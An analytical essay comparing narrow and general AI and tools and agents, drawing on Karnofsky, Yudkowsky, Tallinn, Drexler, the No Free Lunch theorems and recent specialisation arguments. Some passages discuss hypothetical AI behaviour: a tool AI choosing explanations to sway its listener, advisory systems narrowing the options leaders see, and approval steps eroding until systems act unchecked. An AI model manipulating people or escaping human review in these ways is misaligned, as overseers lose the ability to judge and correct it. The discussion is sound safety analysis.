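# Narrow AI systems as an alternative to general AI agents, and what the history of AI subfields shows

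## What narrow, general, tool and agent mean

A narrow AI system does one task, or a few related tasks, and is of little use for anything else. Chess engines and programs that look for tumours in mammograms are narrow. A general model is one trained model that can do many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Since at least 2011, people who worry about losing control of advanced AI have asked whether people could get most of what they want from specialised systems, without general ones that act on their own. Some of those who think so believe that general intelligence is itself a collection of bounded techniques, so little would be lost. Their opponents reply that general agents will be more capable and more profitable, and that a world of narrow systems would not last.

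As of December 2026, general models often work alone on software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR rates models by how long the same tasks take human professionals. In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished some tasks that take professionals about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported further fast gains, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) noted that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

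### How many tasks, and who acts

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task an AI system covers, while "tool" and "agent" describe who takes the action. A tool returns information or a proposal and leaves the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval along the way. Everyday use blurs these two distinctions, because "narrow AI" suggests a program that waits for a question and "general AI" suggests a machine that acts on its own. In fact, narrow and general systems can each be either tools or agents, and all four combinations exist.

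| | Tool (a person acts) | Agent (the system acts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A route finder, such as Google Maps | A trading program that places its own orders; a program that plays Go |
| **General** | A chatbot that only answers, such as the original ChatGPT | A coding agent, such as Claude Code |

Google Maps plans routes but doesn't drive the car. A trading program is just as specialised, but it buys and sells without asking. The original ChatGPT could translate, give advice and write code, but its answers had no effect until somebody used them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can take one instruction and then work through many steps, changing files as it goes.

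In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score four real systems for autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 and 3. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets 1 for generality and Claude gets 3. Waymo's car is therefore the most autonomous of the four but less general than both language models. The scores are the two authors' judgments of four hand-picked systems, so they show that a more autonomous system can be less general, but not how common this is.

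They add two further scales. One of them, efficacy, covers how much a system can change and in what kind of environment, so it is relevant to the distinction between tools and agents. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the world only through people who read its output and decide what to do. A financial adviser program works in a mediated environment if it recommends trades but doesn't execute them, even if its analysis is identical to that of a program that does.

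A tool can become an agent with very little engineering. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that autonomy depends on how someone has configured a system, so the same coding agent may stop for permission or carry on without it. Making a narrow system general is harder, since no setting will make a route finder draft a contract. Making a general system narrow is easy but superficial. A company can tell a general model to answer only questions about parcel deliveries, and the result looks like a narrow system, but the model still has its other abilities.

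Stein also catalogued 177,436 functions that agents can call, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. Functions of the last kind, which include sending email and controlling a browser, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Download figures don't show what agents then did with the functions.

Engineers also call these functions "tools", meaning things an agent uses to act. In the debate over narrow AI, "tool" instead means a system that does not act at all.

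### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularized that second meaning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. The Singularity Institute was a small non-profit that wanted to work out how to make a smarter-than-human machine safe, or "Friendly", before anyone built one. The essay explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. One reason was that the institute assumed, with little argument, that advanced AI would be an agent. After reading a draft, the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that it had not set out its case on tool AI in clear writing, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top of the essay.

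A LessWrong thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the argument. It starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and then displays the best one. The user can change the settings and ask again, or ignore the advice. Karnofsky generalised this into an account with two steps:

- Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data D.
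- A tool then displays the result: what A is, what it would probably lead to, which other actions also score well. An agent executes A.

Tools and agents share the calculation step, which is where all the difficulty lies. Karnofsky held that in most or all modern software, a programmer can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result, and so can always choose to display the result instead of acting on it. His example was Watson, the IBM program that played *Jeopardy!* on television. Watson spoke its answers, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

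The safety claim depends on that separation. The display version contains no instruction to increase P in the world, and so no incentive to mislead the person reading the screen. It might misinterpret the question and rank a poor option first, but the user could catch that error by checking the reasoning.

Karnofsky was defending what he called a tool-AGI, an artificial general intelligence that has ability across every domain but only reports. Later discussion often mistakes this for an argument for narrow AI. In the table, a tool-AGI belongs with the chatbot, far from the route finder he used to explain it. A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone call and email exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had treated "all-domain" and "autonomous" as separate conditions that the machine the institute feared would have to meet. Tallinn suspected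 that the two were less separate in practice. He wrote that a reporting system of this kind would either be safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming, or merely seem safe because everyone was picturing it at work in a narrow domain. Karnofsky did not accept that these were the only two possibilities.

Their exchange also expresses the idea as a short program that runs through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes, keeps the best, and ends with a command to report it. Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program could run on top of this one, query the predictor repeatedly, and act on the results. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, though not definitely. The concession is awkward because, if calculating and acting are separate steps, a less cautious programmer can add back the acting that a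 cautious one left out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Karnofsky had the history of software wrong. He said most code acts without a person's approval. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that makes suggestions because that is the software they interact with. This correction is fair, and it means the narrow-agent cell of the table includes ordinary machinery that few people find alarming.

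Yudkowsky also criticised the display step, which he considered much harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, and no human can verify that the protein folds as claimed, the user has to take the proposal on faith. Requiring the program to make its plans understandable creates another problem, because the program must then choose among explanations by their effect on the listener, which is a kind of optimisation over people. Karnofsky's distinction still describes how a program is built, but it works as a safeguard only to the extent that the user can judge what the program displays. The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools at thinking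 as well as acting.

### Borderline cases

There is still no agreed definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that researchers have used the word in different ways since it entered computer science in the 1970s, and that the leading companies' definitions also differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes that the system does the work. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that directs its own process and its own use of functions, which emphasizes that the model chooses the steps.

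The difference shows up in a common product, the research assistant that takes a question, decides which fifty web pages to read, and returns a report. It fits Anthropic's description of an agent because it picks its own steps, but it also leaves every consequential decision to the reader, as a tool does. Karnofsky wrote that a tool could have a fixed set of safe, simple actions for collecting data, and that its users might gradually stop reviewing its requests for more data once the process had proved reliable. On that view, the research assistant is still a tool with a short list of permitted actions, though the definition doesn't limit how long that list can grow.

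*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead distinguishes tools from agents by whether they follow an instruction or pursue an outcome. It treats "send this email" as an instruction for a tool and "increase customer satisfaction" as a job for an agent. By that test, a program that sends one email on command is a tool even though it acts. That seems right, and it is why the definition of an agent above requires a series of actions and a goal, not just an effect on the world. The cases that matter most for safety meet both tests anyway. An example is a system that a company tells to raise sales and then leaves alone for a week with access to its accounts.

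### Decomposed systems, and three ways of being stable

Most people who favour narrow AI have in mind a decomposed system, a set of separate components that each do a bounded task and together do a larger job. A firm might process its invoices with one model that reads the scanned page, another that matches it to an order, and a third that flags likely fraud. The system also needs orchestration, which means deciding which component runs next and on what input. A clerk, a fixed script or a general model could do this.

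Whether the firm has tools or an agent depends on what connects the three components. If a clerk passes the work along and approves each payment, the firm has three narrow tools. If a general model has instructions to keep suppliers paid and can call the payment function itself, the firm has an agent, even though the components are the same. Developers already build agents roughly like this. Some of the functions that Stein catalogued are as specialised as sending cryptocurrency through a single exchange, and the generality comes from the model that calls them. We can therefore infer little about the whole system from whether its parts are narrow. The technologist Eric Drexler nonetheless based his entire picture of advanced AI on decomposition in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his services model, agents are one optional product among a growing set of task-focused services.

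A world that relied on such systems would be stable if it persisted, and it could fail to persist in three quite different ways.

A set of connected narrow systems could drift into agency. Tallinn's master program is the simplest way this could happen, since it needs only a loop and a goal, with no improvement in any component. It could also happen more slowly, as people drop approval steps one at a time because each comes to seem unnecessary. Whether connected narrow systems stay non-agentic is a question of engineering and habit.

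It could also lose to competitors even if it behaved well. Tallinn predicted in 2011 that rival groups would feel enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human to respond. He gave a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" probability that teams equipped with narrow AI would become powerful enough to keep general AI from arriving at all. General models have since arrived, but it is still unclear whether narrow systems can compete with them on quality and cost, and whether buyers will pay for autonomy when they can have it.

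The last possibility is that governments or companies decide to keep AI narrow, or to keep it from acting alone, and the rules fail. Karnofsky's answer to the case of a programmer who released an agent to gain power was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. Rules might preserve limits on AI that competition would otherwise eliminate, but someone has to be able to detect violations. Whether they can depends on what the rules restrict, and existing proposals differ in whether they limit autonomy, generality or intelligence. An inspector looking for forbidden agents may have to detect that a changed permission setting has made a previously legal coding assistant illegal.

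## The case that general ability is a collection of specialised techniques

Several prominent researchers hold that what people call general intelligence, in both humans and machines, is a collection of many special-purpose abilities, and that trying to build one system that does everything is a mistake. A law that limits general AI depends on a distinction between general systems and others, which these researchers reject.

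This view combines three claims, and a person could accept any one without the others. The first is that human intelligence consists of many limited parts. The second is that "AI" is a label for a bundle of largely unrelated methods. The third is that specialised systems will outperform general ones and drive them out of the market. Whether a world of narrow AI could last depends mostly on the third claim, but much of the argument for that claim relies on the first two.

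### Minds made of simple parts

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the claim about minds its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent. He called them agents, but they are far simpler than what engineers now call AI agents. His running example is a child stacking blocks. A process called Builder makes the tower by switching on three others: one that chooses a place to start, one that adds blocks and one that decides when to stop. The process that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Builder only turns other processes on and off, even though it seems to know how to build towers. Minsky concluded that intelligence comes from the great diversity of such parts rather than from any single principle.

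Minsky's theory explains how general ability could arise from parts that lack it, so it gives no reason to think the whole is narrow. A child who can stack blocks, talk and draw has a broad range of abilities, however many processes produce them. Minsky also thought that the organisation of the parts mattered as much as the parts themselves. He credited his colleague Seymour Papert with the idea that some crucial steps in a child's development come from better ways of managing skills the child already has.

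Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and AI at Carnegie Mellon University, thought psychologists were studying the parts of the mind and neglecting what controls them. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), his comments on a psychology symposium, lists 59 phenomena that experimenters had found and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Newell admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would add up to a theory of mind. A major reason was that psychologists had no model of what he called the control structure, which determines what the mind does next. Without one, researchers could always explain a result by suggesting that the subject had done the task differently, so they could never settle their disputes.

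One of Newell's three remedies was to build a single program that could perform many experimental tasks. He pursued this in a system called Soar until his death in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

Newell's warning counts against treating a list of techniques as an explanation of general ability, because the list leaves out whatever selects and combines them. In a decomposed system, orchestration does this, and it may provide most of the generality. The warning isn't evidence that narrow AI products will fail, because Newell was criticising experimental psychology and explicitly exempted AI, where he thought new programs did everything their predecessors did and more.

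### AI as a bundle of methods

The linguist Emily Bender strongly defends the claim about the field. John McCarthy and his co-authors coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a marketing term from the start, covering the diverse problems they wanted to work on. As a research field, Bender writes, AI can be seen as a collection of specific tasks, including image processing, speech processing, planning and theorem proving, each with its own research community, conferences and journals. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and translate languages are separate systems that people built for separate purposes, but giving them one name suggests that a single flexible technology does all of these things.

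David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, made a related complaint in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column for Communications of the ACM. He wrote that he first heard the term AI more than 50 years ago and had "yet to hear a scientific definition", and he thought the label hid poor work. As a new professor, Parnas had asked Newell and Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral thesis. Neither could answer directly, but each offered to discuss a good thesis and a bad one, and Newell's good example was Floyd's bad one. The thesis described an AI program that took a language's grammar and produced a parser, a program that works out the structure of text in that language. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could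 prove that existing mathematical techniques handled more.

Floyd's objection is a good argument for specialised methods where the mathematics exists, because users can know in advance what those methods will handle. Parnas went further and dismissed artificial neural networks, seeing "no reason to believe this is a practical way to solve problems". That judgment has turned out to be wrong, since the language models that now complete day-long software jobs are neural networks.

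Language models are also the main difficulty for Bender's account. Chess programs and protein predictors are indeed separate systems, but one language model can translate, write code and give advice. Bender argues that such models only manipulate the form of language, and that fluent text leads people to imagine a mind behind it. Even if that is true, the same model still produces both the translation and the code. "AI" is a vague term, but anyone can count the kinds of task a model performs without defining intelligence.

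Bender grants that the field can also be understood as a search for methods that generalise across tasks, and distinguishes several meanings of "generalise". Researchers may mean that a system works on data it hasn't seen before, that one type of algorithm can serve many tasks if engineers train a separate system for each, or, more ambitiously, that a machine learns as flexibly as a person. Bender considers this last goal harmful to the science, partly because researchers have treated a large dataset or a varied set of test questions as proof of general understanding.

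### Whether people are general

People usually take human intelligence as the model for general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who previously led AI research at Meta. They argue that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and that people think their own intelligence is general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that humans are still very useful, so a machine doesn't need to be general to be useful either.

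Generality is about how many kinds of task someone can do, and the chess example shows only that machines can beat people at one of them. A person who plays chess, cooks and repairs bicycles has a wide range even if a machine beats them at all three. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point in reply to LeCun, who had dismissed general intelligence on a podcast in late 2025. Hassabis said it is amazing that humans could have invented chess at all, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

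Hassabis mainly objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain, like the large models behind today's chatbots, has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

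Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. People have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only an infinitesimal share of all possible problems. The share is tiny because even ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2^1024 different rules for producing a yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits.

A more informative way to compare actual systems is to ask how many of the tasks people want done each can do, or learn to do, with realistic resources. Neither side's standard helps much with this comparison. Measured against all possible problems, a person, a chatbot and a route finder all cover almost nothing, although the differences between them are obvious and important. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally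 intelligent.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and his co-authors also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that they summarise as showing that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. They conclude that in practice "generality is intractable".

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search, in which a program tries one option after another to find a good one. Let f be a problem, meaning any function that assigns one of a finite set of scores to each of a finite set of options. Let d be the sequence of scores an algorithm has found after trying m different options. Then for any two algorithms a and b,

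Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. That holds even if one of them searches carefully and the other picks options at random.

A parallel result holds for learning from labelled examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state that if there are k possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on examples it hasn't seen. With two labels that is 50%, the same as guessing.

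Suppose each day is either dry or wet, and a forecaster sees the weather on two days and has to predict the third. One simple rule, "same again", is to predict that the third day will be like the second.

| First two days | "Same again" predicts | If the third day is dry | If the third day is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry, wet | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet, dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
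| Wet, wet | Wet | Wrong | Right |

The rule is right in four of the eight possible histories, and the opposite rule, which always predicts a change, is right in the other four. Every other rule is also right in four, because any first two days can be followed by either a dry third day or a wet one. If all eight histories are equally likely, the past contains no information about the future.

Now suppose that three dry days in a row and three wet days in a row each occur three-eighths of the time, and that the other six histories share the remaining quarter equally. "Same again" is then right five times out of six, and the opposite rule once in six. The theorem still holds, but it no longer applies to this forecaster because the histories are not equally likely.

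### From the theorem to real problems

Real problems are more like the second case. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if all possible histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search algorithms have the same average performance on a finite set of problems if and only if each problem is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the scores among the options in any problem always gives a problem that is also in the set. The condition is demanding. If the set includes a map of mountain heights, it must also include every random shuffling of those heights, most of which would put summits next to valley floors and look like no landscape on Earth. They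 report that the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, used the even spread of problems as a tool for proving other results and never claimed that real problems are spread that way (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). He also warns that knowing the spread is uneven isn't enough to choose an algorithm. In a town where wet and dry days tend to alternate, for instance, a forecaster should predict the opposite of today's weather, not more of the same. An algorithm does well when it matches the problems it is used on, so anyone who wants one algorithm for many domains has to assume something that is true of all of them.

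Lattimore and Hutter assume that simple problems, meaning those with short descriptions, are more likely than complex ones. They prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, although they call this result "extremely weak". Wolpert responds that they have just assumed a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with the no free lunch theorem. He is right, but specialised systems also depend on assumptions about the problems they will meet. The case for general systems depends on whether one broad assumption fits the real world well enough to be useful.

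There is some evidence that real-world data are much simpler than random data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured simplicity by compression, since data that contain a pattern can be stored in less space. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits, but when the researchers used neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, most sets of labels shrank well below their original size. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images for networks designed for computer vision. The tables lacked the spatial structure of photographs, but the researchers could still prove that the networks would do much better than chance on new examples.

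This is good evidence against the idea that every domain needs its own learning method. It is weaker evidence against specialised products, because a vision network that predicts airline delays better than chance may still do worse than a program designed for that task.

The theorem doesn't support specialised methods either. Averaged over all possible problems, a method designed for protein folding does no better than guessing. The theorem is also about learning algorithms, whereas the debate over narrow AI is mostly about finished systems. A company could use one learning algorithm to train a thousand narrow systems, each on different data. Those systems would be specialised, but the technique behind them would be general, which is roughly the opposite of the claim that general ability is a collection of specialised techniques.

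### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and his co-authors have a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Computing power and energy are limited, so a system that concentrates on one task should do better at it than a system that spreads the same resources over many. They compare this to evolution, where an animal that can live in many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any of them, and to markets, where competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. Their main example from AI is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made major progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by using an architecture and training designed for that task. They doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry could match a specialist at either.

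They take the argument to its limit with an imagined system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks, so that each task's share approaches zero. Nobody is proposing to build such a system, and with a finite number of tasks, the outcome depends on how much the tasks have in common. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can harm it when they compete for space in the model. Working with proteins and doing laundry have very little in common. Reading contracts and reading insurance claims have much more in common, and a great deal of office work involves tasks that are similarly related.

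Their argument from planning has a similar weakness. They note that even simple, formally defined planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, and that a specialised planner can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. A general system can do the same once it knows which problem it faces, so it can plan a delivery route without having to solve every planning problem.

Some large models send each input to only a small part of the network. Goldfeder and his co-authors regard this as an admission that breadth requires specialisation. If they are right, it supports something like Minsky's picture of the mind, but it doesn't support the claim about products, because the customer still buys one general model with the specialised parts inside it.

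The four authors also accept the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's observation that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. That is plausible for tasks with their own kind of data and a precise measure of success. Only direct comparisons between general and specialised models can settle how far it extends to ordinary work.

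### Fast adaptation is a general ability

Goldfeder and his co-authors propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal for AI research, rather than a fixed set of narrow programs. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun similarly describes intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, rather than as accumulated knowledge or skills.

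Most people would call a system general if it could quickly learn any useful task. The authors avoid the word because the system would not be good at everything at once, and because they would exclude useless tasks, although they don't define "useful". They also expect the system to consist of many different models working together. These distinctions are reasonable, but they concern how the system is built and what it can do at a given time. The ability to learn whatever task comes next is still a general ability, and by this account the most valuable one.

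A plan to rely on narrow AI depends heavily on who or what builds the narrow systems. If human engineers build each one, they decide which tasks machines learn. If a fast-learning system can produce them on demand, its owner can have one for almost any job, including jobs that a regulator wanted no machine to do. Restricting the finished narrow systems would then achieve little unless the restrictions also covered the system that produces them. Drexler's services model raises the same problem, since it includes services that develop other services.

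## Drexler's case for AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler has made probably the most detailed case for relying on many specialised AI systems. Like Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, Drexler thought that limited parts could together produce general ability. He applied the idea to the AI industry, whereas Minsky had applied it to the mind. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, collects forty short sections, most of which he had already circulated online.

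Drexler was responding to a scenario that many people worried about AI took for granted at the time. In it, someone builds a machine that repeatedly improves its own design until it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The machine then pursues goals of its own. Drexler argued that people could have everything useful that such a machine would offer without building it.

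### Research that speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepted that AI could come to improve AI very quickly, but he thought this needed no self-improving machine. His argument is short:

- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
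- The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks.
- Advances in AI will therefore automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler labelled his opening premise as an assumption. Someone who doubts that AI can take over every human task can reject it, but his intended opponents had to accept it because they already expected a machine that could do everything.

AI research includes inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. A system that designs chips doesn't need to be able to write benchmarks. By 2018, programs could search for good network designs and training settings, although people still had to decide what the programs would search through. As more of these tasks become automatic, each improved tool helps produce the next, so the technology improves without any single system having to modify itself.

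Drexler also separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans the two go together, but engineers can train a system, freeze it and sell the frozen version. If N self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, for example, the centre gathers experience N times as fast as a single car would, and each car bears only 1/N of the cost of training. The developer can also test an update before any car receives it, which isn't possible with a machine that keeps rewriting itself while it works.

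Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. If a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres, one service could interpret the request, others could propose a design, train the system and test it, and another could watch for mistakes once the hospital starts using it. Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a collection of services that includes building new services is generally intelligent, even if no single system in it is. He called such a collection "comprehensive AI services", where "comprehensive" means the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

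### Translation as a model of safe AI

Translation was Drexler's main example of a system that could have knowledge of almost anything and still be safe. A perfect translation system would need knowledge of sport, chemistry, philosophy and people's motives, since texts refer to all of them. But its only task would be to turn one piece of text into another. The task would then be over, and the system would have no goal that depended on what happened next.

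Existing systems gave the example some support. Google had trained a single network to translate between twelve language pairs. It had 278 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, no more than Google's network for a single pair, and it translated almost as well. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar representations. The network had therefore learned something about meaning that didn't depend on any one language, without learning to do anything besides translate.

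Drexler thought stronger optimisation would keep such systems on task. Developers want translations that are good and cheap, and a system that uses computing power on anything else costs more. People commonly fear the opposite, that pushing a system to perform better makes it more likely to do something unintended. Drexler's argument holds for tasks with a limited scope and budget. He warned that the same broad knowledge would be very dangerous in autonomous corporations that pursued profit without constraint, and he left open how many tasks resemble translation.

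Few of the jobs companies now give AI are as naturally limited as translation. Drexler described the translator as a function from one string of text to another, but that description also fits the language model inside a coding agent, which reads and writes text while other software carries out its commands. A translator is safe because engineers trained it only to translate and because people, rather than machines, act on what it writes. A general model asked to translate lacks the protection of narrow training, and it can run commands if a developer connects it to a computer.

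### Whether agents add anything

In section 12 of the report, Drexler claimed that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He considered two reasons people might build them anyway. The first is that self-improving AI may produce them almost unavoidably, which he answered with his account of research automation. The second is that they may be uniquely useful. He replied that customers want particular things, such as a self-driving car, a spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem, and that none of these requires every ability at once. A general capacity to build new services can satisfy general demand.

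A single agent that did everything would still have to do the same work, including the research, but inside a system where nobody could inspect it. With separate services, a developer can test a component alone, ask several systems for competing designs, and use others to look for flaws.

Drexler was arguing against an opaque machine that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. He was not arguing against agents in the sense used so far, which he expected people to want and included among his services. A coding agent that works alone for a day and then stops would count as a service. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a world with only tools and no agents, and the growth of today's agents doesn't refute it.

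It also leaves out convenience, since two arrangements can perform the same functions but involve different amounts of work for the customer. A business that buys twelve services has to specify a task for each, or buy another service to do that. Drexler's answer was that coordination can be a service too, with a seamless interface to all the others. To the customer, this would look very much like a general agent, so the two would differ mostly in what happens behind the interface.

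### Who makes the strategic decisions

Competition could still push people to let AI decide. In section 27, Drexler accepted this for what he called tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a person would be too slow. He argued that strategic decisions are different because quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Drexler pointed out that the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for very fast retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could quickly pick from a list of good options by instinct. He expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone removed them by force.

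That is a good reply to the claim that leaders must hand over control or lose, but it is less convincing about how much control they would keep. Whoever writes the list of options limits what a leader can choose, and a leader who can't judge the options is only formally in charge. Drexler proposed that systems set out the costs and risks of each option without trying to make any of them attractive, and that rival systems criticise the proposals. But he admitted that competition could reward advice that people find perversely appealing.

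Drexler's argument applies much better to the decisions of a company's board than to those made in the rest of the firm. Most company decisions fall somewhere between missile guidance and grand strategy, such as which supplier to use, how to answer a complaint, or whether to fix a bug now or next month. A person could review each one, but reviews take time and the stakes are usually low, so companies have an incentive to stop reviewing them.

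### How narrow systems would be coordinated

In the report's closing sections, Drexler argued that broad ability normally comes from coordinating narrower abilities. A large company can do things no individual can because its chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff each learn and work separately. These fields have little to do with one another day to day, so merging them would bring little benefit. He expected AI to follow the same pattern.

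People also specialise because they learn slowly and few have time to master both organic chemistry and finance, a cause that doesn't apply to machines. Drexler acknowledged this, but thought that similar considerations applied to machine learning, where they turned out to be much weaker. A developer can train one model on both the chemistry and the finance literature, then run as many copies of it as the developer's computers allow.

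Drexler also explained how a large collection of services might find the right one for each request. The method is to describe every task and every service by a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar ones point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a task q and a service k is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, and close to 0 for most pairs of random vectors with many dimensions. Suppose three numbers stand for language, chemistry and images, and a request to translate a chemistry paper is (0.8, 0.6, 0). An image labeller at (0, 0, 1) scores 0, and a general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8. A translator trained on chemistry, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), scores 0.96, so it gets the request. Real systems use far more dimensions, and Alibaba was already using a fast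 search of this kind to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

Drexler pictures each service as covering some of the possible tasks, as a tile covers part of a floor. A request that falls in a gap between services goes to a slower service, which trains a new system to handle it. If that fails, the request goes to research services that look for better designs and training methods.

This method can send a well-defined task to a specialist, but large jobs are rarely well defined. "Open a factory in Portugal" isn't close to any one service. Something has to break the job into permits, hiring and machinery, put these steps in order, and change the plan if the city refuses a permit. Drexler expected high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones, but vector matching doesn't explain how they would decide what to delegate. General language models now do much of this work.

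### General models arrive

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, within weeks of Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract picture still fitted reality quite well, but he acknowledged that the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general technology was translating, summarising, holding conversations, answering medical questions and writing computer code.

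He made two larger concessions. Language models were evidence that general agents were easier to develop than he had believed, and he now thought people would probably develop them, even though services had reduced their value. He also accepted that one system could have a very wide range of abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unified agents would be more valuable or safer.

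Drexler saw support for his case in the new technology, because a general model is easy to specialise, either through further training on examples from one field or just through written instructions. He was right about this, and it explains why so many single-purpose products now run on general models. But these products are narrow only in their role, like the general model that answers only questions about parcel deliveries.

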